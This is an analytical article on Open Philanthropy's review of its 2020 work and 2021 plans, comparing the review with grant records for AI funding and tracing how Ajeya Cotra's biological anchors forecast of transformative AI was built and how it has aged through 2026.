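# Open Philanthropy's Review "Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021"

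## What the review says about 2020 and promises for 2021

*Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* is an annual review of the work of Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, written by Holden Karnofsky, then its chief executive. In about 2,000 words, it compares the organisation's results with the goals set a year earlier and states new goals for 2021. It covers every cause that Open Philanthropy funded, including farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and risks from advanced AI. One of the longer passages concerns research on how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

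Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and took its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz were its main funders, and it advised them on what to support. In a January 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy stated that the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision on how to divide their capital. The totals in the review are therefore for grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

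The review came out on 23 April 2021 and its predecessor on 1 May 2020, according to Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews*, an index of these posts. The 2021 date is consistent with the text, in which Karnofsky cited a report listed under 25 March 2021 in Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts*. He therefore published goals for 2021 nearly four months into the year, and some of what he counted as progress in 2020 happened in those months.

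### The terms the review relies on

The AI research turns on the idea of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition with three ways to qualify:

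- AI systems could perform, unaided, all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

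None of these requires a machine with human-like consciousness or the full range of human abilities. In the same post, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that without that belief, AI risk would probably still be a focus area, but he would not rank it as highly as he planned to. He also conceded that the estimate drew on many undocumented conversations, which left outsiders little to examine.

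Worldview investigations were meant to address such beliefs. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky described a research function that would identify debatable views that the choice of causes depended on, study the arguments on both sides and write them up so that others could criticise them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036, the end of the 20-year period in the 2016 post.

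Longtermist giving aims for good outcomes for civilisation over the very long run and includes the work on AI risk and biosecurity. Near-termist giving aims for verifiable benefit within our lifetimes, relies more on strong evidence, and leaves more room to learn and change course. Karnofsky was already looking for a better name for the near-termist side. Two months later, in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*, he renamed it Global Health and Wellbeing and announced that Alexander Berger would lead it as co-chief executive, while he himself kept the longtermist work.

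### Results against the 2020 goals

Under each heading, Karnofsky quoted a passage from the previous review and then answered it. This is useful because a manager who has to reprint last year's words cannot quietly soften them. But its usefulness depends on which passages he quotes, and that choice made a difference for the AI reports.

Open Philanthropy aimed to recommend over $200 million in grants in 2020 across six focus areas and GiveWell's top charities, and Karnofsky reported that it did. The goal was easy because it required no growth. Karnofsky had already reported over $200 million for 2019 in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. The lack of growth was deliberate, as he had written in the 2018 review that several more years might pass before the organisation sought to raise its annual giving significantly.

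The AI highlights were continued support for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University; a third class of AI Fellows; and several grants for research on adversarial robustness, the ability of AI systems to withstand inputs designed to fool them. Karnofsky also listed highlights for the other focus areas and a set of COVID-19 response grants. Giving to smaller causes such as immigration policy and land use reform stayed low, as planned.

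For near-termist giving, the goal was a working model of how much to spend each year. Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta, two members of the research staff, built a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with different draws for the uncertain inputs. The choice it addresses is whether a dollar does more good now or later. Four of its inputs were:

- how quickly opportunities get worse as the organisation spends more within one year;
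- how fast good opportunities disappear over time as the world improves;
- how fast other donors increase their own spending;
- the return the organisation can expect on money it keeps invested.

High investment returns favour waiting. The case for spending now is stronger if the world is improving quickly or other donors are about to arrive, because the best opportunities will soon be gone. Steep diminishing returns within a single year favour spreading the money over several years. GiveWell preferred funding that grew gradually because it expected to find more cost-effective opportunities in the coming years, and the staff took this into account too. According to Karnofsky, the model informed a decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. Favaloro and Gupta had not yet written it up, so nobody outside Open Philanthropy could test its inputs.

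Impact evaluation went less well. In the 2018 review Karnofsky had proposed an internal function to give "some degree of independent assessment" of how grants had performed, because until then the programme teams had reviewed their own portfolios. A year later the staff had finished one major case study and were working on several smaller write-ups. Much of this work drew on frank conversations with grantees, and Karnofsky judged it unsuitable for publication. For 2020 the organisation aimed only to develop a process robust enough that it would be comfortable starting to hire for the team, and to have a job description ready. Instead it "temporarily deprioritized" the work, which Karnofsky attributed to changes of personnel and a decision to put the search for new causes first. He intended to resume later but expected no significant progress in 2021.

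Hiring was not a major focus for 2020, and Karnofsky only named nine new staff and described their teams in one sentence. Romero (2021) gave their job titles and starting dates in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)*. Four started in 2020 and five between January and April 2021. Three took operational posts, as finance manager, recruiter and in-house counsel. Gupta, Emily Oehlsen and Otis Reid became research fellows and worked mainly on finding new causes. The other three worked at least partly on AI or the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Asya Bergal, a programme associate who started in April 2021, worked on AI grantmaking. Adam Mohsen-Breen, a staff assistant, divided his time between AI governance and farm animal welfare, and Eli Rose made grants to build effective altruism communities.

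Outreach to other donors remained a low priority, as planned. Open Philanthropy continued to work with donors interested in its more mature areas, especially criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and to advise major donors who approached it. In its previous review, Open Philanthropy had announced a partnership in which Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would initially provide about $5 million a year for longtermist grants. Karnofsky gave no update on the partnership in 2021.

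### The three draft reports

In May 2020, Karnofsky described three worldview investigation write-ups in progress on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. He wrote that all three were in relatively late stages and that staff could finish them within months, though perhaps not in a form fit for the public. In his list of goals, he hoped that "this year we will finalize the three draft reports". The 2021 review reprints the description of the drafts but leaves out this goal, so readers can't tell from the review alone that there was a target of finishing them in 2020.

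Karnofsky answered that the organisation had "completed and published a number of reports" on the question, "three of which are publicly available". The wording is odd, since published reports are normally public, and may mean that other reports circulated only among staff. He named Joseph Carlsmith's report on the computing power needed to match the human brain, Ajeya Cotra's on AI timelines, and Tom Davidson's on artificial general intelligence. These are very probably the three drafts of 2020, which he had not named at the time.

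Open Philanthropy announced Carlsmith's report on 8 September 2020, but Davidson's appeared on 25 March 2021, almost three months after the year ended. Cotra's was public by October 2020, but as a draft, and Karnofsky still called it a draft in the same sentence that counted it as complete. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) told readers that her numerical estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not fully incorporated the feedback she had received. She asked them not to share the key graphics widely, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors. Five weeks after the review, the host of a podcast interview with Cotra, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), still introduced the work as a draft.

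On a strict reading, then, Open Philanthropy publicly finalised one of the three reports in 2020. A more charitable reading is possible, because "finalize" need not have meant "publish", Davidson may have finished his text some time before it appeared, and Karnofsky was reporting on the twelve months since his last review. Even so, only two of the three were final by April 2021. The delay is unremarkable for research that Karnofsky had already called harder than expected, and anyone could read Cotra's argument. But "completed" was too strong a word for her report. In its July 2021 newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2021) left out the qualification that her report was a draft and summarised the review as noting "the completion of a number of reports".

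Karnofsky had also expected to keep building the worldview investigations team, and he quoted his earlier remark that this was "a very hard area to hire for". He did not report whether hiring had become easier, and Romero's profiles list none of the nine new staff as members of that team. Karnofsky added a finished report that was not among the original three, David Roodman's model of past and future economic growth.

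### Goals for 2021

The plan for 2020 had six headings. The plan for 2021 has three, with no entries for impact evaluation, hiring or outreach:

- **Continued grantmaking.** Open Philanthropy expected to recommend over $200 million across the same six focus areas and GiveWell's top charities, with other areas staying at a relatively low level.
- **Worldview investigations.** It expected to publish at least two more reports on transformative AI in 2021, covering "timelines and risks". It was also revising certain values that guide near-termist choices, such as the economic worth of a year of healthy life.
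- **Other cause prioritisation work.** "By this time next year" it hoped to have shared its model of near-termist spending over time and to have launched multiple searches for programme officers in new areas.

The deadlines under the last heading are loose. Elsewhere in the review, Karnofsky hoped to share the model and launch the searches "this year", meaning by December 2021, whereas "by this time next year" runs to April 2022. The searches were a near-termist project that would follow from research into possible new causes. His examples were South Asian air quality, funding for global health research, and education in low-income countries.

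### What the review leaves out

Karnofsky gave no dollar total for AI. The only sum he gave for a particular cause was $100 million for GiveWell's top charities, which leaves over $100 million of the "over $200 million" total for six focus areas, several smaller ones and the pandemic grants combined. He also did not divide the total between longtermist and near-termist giving, although a year earlier he had called it reasonably likely that more than half of all available capital would eventually go to longtermist giving.

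Karnofsky also did not evaluate any individual grant. The highlights list recipients and sometimes a purpose, but not what a grantee achieved or whether the staff would make the same grant again. The review contains no plan for longtermist hiring, though one may have existed, since Karnofsky covered the whole organisation in a few pages and may have left staffing plans to other documents.

The review is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy's leadership intended and what it chose to count as progress. It is most credible where it is unflattering, as when it reports that impact evaluation was postponed, because an organisation gains little by inventing a delay. Its claims about publications are easy to check against dates. It cannot establish that the grants did any good, because the people who set the goals also judged the results, and the impact evaluation work that might have provided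 a second opinion was on hold. The results of AI grants would be hard to judge even for an independent evaluator. Karnofsky wrote in his June 2021 announcement that it is very hard to know whether longtermist work is on track to have an impact, and that some of its key premises may not become clear for decades.

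## What the grant records show about AI funding in 2020

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each publish a database of grants, and these supply many of the figures missing from the review. They also show that two of the four AI highlights Karnofsky listed for 2020, the grants to CHAI and CSET, date from January 2021. The highlights omit a 2020 grant more than three times the size of the fellowship programme's.

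### The grants behind the highlights

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, received $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, the award renewed an August 2016 grant and was meant to let CHAI expand its research and student training. The amount reflects an April 2024 update, so Karnofsky may have had a different sum in mind.

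The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also received its grant in January 2021. Open Philanthropy had launched the think tank two years earlier with a five-year grant. In August 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38,920,000 over three years for general support, particularly for work on security and AI, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. That award, more than three times as large as CHAI's, came too late to be included in the review.

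Staff may well have approved both grants in late 2020, so the January dates do not mean that Karnofsky misreported the year. After conditionally approving a university grant, Open Philanthropy may need a few weeks to settle the details before it formally recommends the grant to a funder. It had also counted CSET's launch grant, the largest recommendation of 2019, in its 2018 review. This is a reasonable way for an organisation to describe its own decisions, but it means that nobody can check the reviews by adding up a calendar year's grants in the database.

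The robustness grants concern adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool AI systems. In a typical case, an attacker takes a photograph that a model classifies correctly, calculates which tiny changes to the pixels would most increase the model's error, and applies them. The picture looks the same to a person, but the model misclassifies it. Resistance to such inputs matters for safety because a model that does well on ordinary inputs can still fail badly when someone is trying to make it fail.

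Karnofsky did not name the researchers. Six grants, each lasting three years, fit his description:

- Aleksander Madry, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): $1,430,000
- Wieland Brendel, University of Tübingen: $590,000
- Dawn Song, University of California, Berkeley: $330,000
- Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon University: $330,000
- Matthias Hein, University of Tübingen: $300,000
- Cihang Xie, University of California, Santa Cruz: $265,000

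These grants total $3,245,000, and Madry's makes up 44% of that. Open Philanthropy dates Xie's grant to January 2021, and some of the others may have been made too late to be included in the review.

Good Ventures' grant record, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*, dates the award to May 2020. Open Philanthropy chose ten doctoral students in machine learning from more than 380 applicants and estimated the cost at $2.3 million over five years, or about $46,000 per student per year. It wanted to support promising researchers and build a community among them, and it gave them broad freedom to decide which research would be most valuable. One fellow, Dan Hendrycks at Berkeley, was studying how models perform in unfamiliar conditions and how to measure their alignment with human values. Another, Cody Coleman at Stanford, was trying to make state-of-the-art machine learning cheaper, which is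 less directly connected to safety.

### Grants that the highlights leave out

The largest of these went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750, its largest to date. Together with about $1.06 million still to come from a 2019 grant, this gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

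Open Philanthropy's database lists the full $7,703,750 for the 2020 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, with an award date of February 2020. MIRI first credited the other $1.46 million to Open Philanthropy's partnership with Ben Delo. It later added a note that Open Philanthropy had decided not to proceed with the partnership and that other funders had covered Delo's share.

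Karnofsky described his list as "some highlights", so he didn't have to include MIRI. He may also have counted the grant towards 2019, since the previous review listed continued support for MIRI among that year's highlights. However, a February 2019 grant would explain that mention equally well.

According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations". It was unconvinced by MIRI's approach to AI safety and found the technical quality of the research hard to evaluate. In 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. By 2020 Open Philanthropy still saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and a committee set the size of the new grant by combining its members' judgements. The public record doesn't explain why the members thought that amount was right.

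The other omissions were smaller. Ought, a research organisation featured in the 2019 highlights, received about $1.6 million in January. Longterm Wiki's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2020)* lists $550,688 for Neil Thompson's group at MIT to study how better algorithms affect economic growth, how much computing power machine learning methods use, and what deep learning projects cost. Good Ventures lists two October grants to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for projects on AI governance and security. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* lists a $50,000 grant, made through MIRI in November, to AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about advanced AI.

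| Recipient | Amount | Award date | In the review's AI highlights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7,703,750 | February 2020 | No |
| AI Fellows, 2020 class | about $2,300,000 | May 2020 | Yes |
| Ought | about $1,600,000 | January 2020 | No |
| MIT (Neil Thompson) | $550,688 | 2020 | No |
| Center for a New American Security (two grants) | $141,094 | October 2020 | No |
| AI Impacts | $50,000 | November 2020 | No |

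### AI's share of the total

The grants in the table total about $12.3 million. If Open Philanthropy recommended $200 million in all, that is about 6%. GiveWell's top charities accounted for $100 million, and the AI grants make up about 12% of the remaining $100 million.

Counting the year as Karnofsky did adds CHAI and the six robustness grants, which raises the sum to about $27.5 million, or 14% of $200 million. CSET's January grant would raise it further. The percentages are rough because "over $200 million" is only a lower bound. The dollar amounts are also commitments over several years. CHAI's award adds nearly $12 million to a single year's total, although the centre would receive the money over five years.

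The AI sums are probably too low as well. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the organisation publishes almost all its grants but withholds some to protect grantees' safety or privacy, or to avoid helping their political opponents. It sometimes delays a page or combines several grants on one. A search of the AI category can also miss relevant grants. In November 2020, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, received $176,000 for educational materials about advanced AI, but Longterm Wiki lists the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks.

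In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) looked for trends across the 107 grants in the AI category. Grilo relied on the website's labels because the downloadable database listed only three grants in that category. After converting the amounts to 2020 dollars, Grilo fitted one straight line to the size of individual grants and another to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021.

A line fitted to the seven yearly totals rises by $9.3 million a year and explains 42% of the variation between them, but the evidence for a steady rise is weak. The p-value is 0.114, so if there were no underlying trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. Grilo misread this as roughly 90% confidence that giving had grown. The standard error of $4.9 million implies a 90% interval for the slope from just below zero to about $19 million a year. The size of individual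 grants showed no meaningful trend, as the fitted line explained only 0.4% of the variation.

Grilo extended the line to predict $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030, allowing for inflation. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected $70.4 million and $125 million for those years. Extending the line backwards from Grilo's projections gives about $50 million for 2020, roughly four times the sum of the grants in the table. Even if the table misses several grants, 2020 looks like a low year by award date. 2021 looks much higher, partly because it includes the CHAI and CSET awards.

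After a reader's comment, Grilo tested the distribution of grant sizes and found it consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which a few very large grants account for much of the money. A single grant can therefore change a year's total considerably, and moving the January 2021 grants to December 2020 would change two of the seven data points behind the trend.

### The purpose of the governance grants

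Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed public explanation of part of this spending in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a post Open Philanthropy dates to 8 December 2020. His definition of AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect what AI does to society, including companies' internal decisions as well as government actions.

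Muehlhauser's example of success was the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. Its report impressed the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced the bill to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, and accepted that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective.

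He thought the main difficulty was "sign uncertainty", meaning that staff often could not tell whether achieving a goal would be good or bad in the long run. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

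This kind of doubt can eliminate the case for a grant. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit would produce 40 units on average. If that 40% were instead a 20% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the average would be zero.

Some governance grants paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, including work at GovAI, a research group. Others supported goals that the staff already favoured, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy also funded scholarships and career advice to bring people into the field, and training and advice for governments and companies. Muehlhauser gave the think tanks CSET and the Wilson Center as examples of this advisory work.

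He said much less about results. He listed work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, including studies of semiconductor supply chains and the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional staff. But he chose the examples regardless of whether Open Philanthropy had paid for them. He also presumed that each had helped only very slightly, typically with some doubt about whether it had helped at all. He was candid about these limits, but the list cannot show whether the governance grants were good value.

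### What followed the grants

Open Philanthropy continued to fund several of the same people and lines of work. Xie received another $114,000, which supported two graduate students. Aditi Raghunathan, who first received support in August 2021, later received $343,235 over three years for research on adversarial examples at Carnegie Mellon. Open Philanthropy also made robustness grants of $575,000 for Matthias Bethge at Tübingen and $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. Repeat funding suggests that the staff still thought the work worthwhile, but it does not show that AI systems became harder to fool. The grant descriptions list purposes and amounts, not findings.

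Open Philanthropy funded two more classes of the fellowship. In April 2021, the month of the review, it chose four fellows from 397 applicants at a cost of about $1 million, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*. In 2022 it supported eleven more with about $1.84 million. Open Philanthropy's list of classes ends there and gives a total cost of $8.71 million for all five. To judge whether the money was well spent, one would need to know what the fellows did afterwards and how many would have worked on AI safety anyway.

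Other donors' decisions offer a limited outside check on the MIRI grant. In the same announcement, MIRI reported $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, so Open Philanthropy was not alone in thinking MIRI worth funding. But the Berkeley grant was half of what MIRI had expected, and the two together equaled about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grant.

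## The forecasts of transformative AI and their influence on funding

The grant records do not show which beliefs about AI made a grant look worthwhile, so the best public sources for those beliefs are the four reports that Karnofsky counted as progress in the 2021 review. Three answer narrow questions. The fourth, Ajeya Cotra's draft, uses an estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI to calculate the probability of its arrival for each year, and it became the centre of a long dispute.

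### The three narrower reports

Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power is needed to match what the human brain does. He compared several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons and scaling up from the computation needed to reproduce a well-understood piece of neural tissue. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software. The estimate does not cover how hard it would be to create that software.

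Tom Davidson asked what probability of artificial general intelligence would be reasonable for someone who knew little except how long researchers had been trying to build it. His method treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed trial. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(n + 300). The 64 failures by 2020 then leave about a 4% chance over the following 16 years. Davidson also counted trials by the growth of research effort and computing power, which gives higher figures. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists his results as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

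To study what the long history of economic growth implies about the future, David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, a period in which growth tended to speed up as the economy became larger. Extended forward, the model reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, the result is better read as a warning against assuming steady growth than as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

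### How biological anchors works

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. She asked when some project could afford to train such a system, which depends on how much computation training would take with the methods of 2020 and how quickly that amount would become affordable.

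Nobody knew the answer to the first question, so Cotra used the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six ways of estimating the computation needed to produce something like it. These are the anchors. She gave each a probability distribution and a weight:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
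| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 15% | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

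In its summary of the draft, Epoch AI rounds some of these medians differently, by up to a factor of ten. The weights add up to 90% because Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The three horizon anchors assume different horizons. A horizon is roughly the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, whereas a model that learns to run research projects might need weeks of work before it gets any. Cotra estimated the total training computation by multiplying the computation a brain-like model uses per second by the number of training examples and the length of each example. The horizon can change the estimate by a factor of a billion, and she considered it the largest source of uncertainty.

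For the second question she extended three trends:

- **Hardware.** A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that amount would double every 2.5 years, levelling off after roughly a millionfold improvement.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. The total saving could not exceed a factor of between 100 and 100,000, depending on the anchor.
- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The budget would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

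### From a training requirement to a date

The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight, so it makes a good example. Its compute requirement halves every two years and can fall at most a thousandfold, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The calculation below applies these limits abruptly rather than gradually, and assumes US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP the budget buys | FLOP needed |
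|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $427 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The budget falls short by a factor of about 13 million in 2025 and is first large enough in 2044. Because 3 × 10³⁴ is a median, this anchor alone implies about a 50% chance by then.

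For each year, the full model takes the share of each anchor's distribution that lies below the affordable amount, multiplies it by the anchor's weight and adds up the results. In 2044, half of the medium-horizon distribution lies below that amount, so that anchor contributes half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points. The reserved 10% never contributes, so the total cannot exceed 90%.

Epoch AI reports Cotra's results as about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She estimated about a 15% chance by 2036, the end of the 20-year period in Karnofsky's 2016 post. That supported his earlier figure of at least 10%, but Open Philanthropy's most detailed forecast still gave about an 85% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by then.

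Cotra thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near future, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delay. She thought it underestimated the chance in the distant future, since researchers would have had time to find cheaper methods.

### How the forecast has aged

Within two years, Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research, because the resulting systems would quickly help to build better ones. It also seemed possible for AI to learn that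 research from short tasks, which made the anchors that required less computation more plausible.

She also corrected her figure for the price of computation, because a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much as she had assumed. In the example above, that correction alone moves the date from 2044 to 2040.

Cotra's forecast of spending did much better. In her draft, she predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This was much closer to what happened than the 2022 forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, who expected $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. With the panel's forecasts, her model gives about a 3% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2030, compared with her 8%.

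The most thorough public post-mortem of Cotra's forecasts is Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Using an earlier comparison by John Crox, Alexander found that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with its efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of her forecast of 3.6-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into a later model by Davidson, the estimated date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030.

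Cotra's figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a broad, transformative task to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her adjustment increased the error but explains only part of it, since the study's rate was itself an improvement of only about 70% a year.

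The forecast depended on the limit on algorithmic progress as well as its speed. In the medium-horizon example, a threefold improvement every year would reach the thousandfold limit by 2027, and the forecast date would still be 2044. Without the limit, it would be 2033. Alexander's conclusion that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would nearly have fixed the forecast therefore overstates the effect of that correction for this anchor.

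A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found another problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But the model starts counting algorithmic improvements from 2020. If the same estimate had described the methods of 2000, halving the computing requirement every two years would have cut it about a thousandfold by 2020. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this, and the objection looks sound.

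Commentators also disagree about whether the anchors deserve any credit. Alexander argued that the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, leaving the average near the most plausible one. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) rejects this defence. Rough estimates work when each guess is wrong by a factor of about two, because errors in different directions partly offset each other. But the evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, and a process that produces such an estimate gives little reason to trust its other results. This criticism of the method is fair, but the figures for algorithms better explain the size of the error.

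### Forecasts in late 2026

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. In March 2026, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. In January she had expected the best system at the end of the year to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March she expected that task length to exceed 100 hours. She gave full automation of AI research about a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and considered it much more likely within three or five years. This milestone differs from the one in her 2020 draft but is close to the lower bar she adopted in 2022.

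Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November, the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure with METR's tests. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

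Others expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, though Erdil saw about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reported that task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times longer than those Google recorded.

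Alexander wrote in February that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Such dates were common among experts a few years earlier. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, machine learning researchers gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a median date of 2059, according to Epoch AI.

The survey asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a more demanding milestone than Cotra's, since AI could transform the economy well before reaching it. The answers are also four years old, so they cannot show what experts believe now. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so her median forecast of 2050 has not strictly been proved wrong, though several of its inputs have.

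### Did the forecasts control the money?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten, treated the argument as important partly because Open Philanthropy probably supplied most of the money in AI safety. Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's objections most persuasive. The first was that the computation in brains or in evolution is no guide to what an engineered system needs. The second was that AI advances through unpredictable changes of method, which a smooth trend in efficiency cannot capture. For example, if algorithms had only become 50 times more efficient, researchers should have been able to reproduce any feat of 2021 with pre-deep-learning techniques and 50 times the computation.

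Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, argued that much of Yudkowsky's critique attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly avoided, such as that developers would actually use the brute-force route. She had argued that by the time developers could afford that route, somebody might well have built transformative AI by it or by a cheaper one. This is a good answer to the objection about changes of method, but it makes the forecast closer to a latest plausible date than to a best guess. Yudkowsky later summarised his position similarly, saying that nobody knew the date, but that if Cotra insisted on hearing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long.

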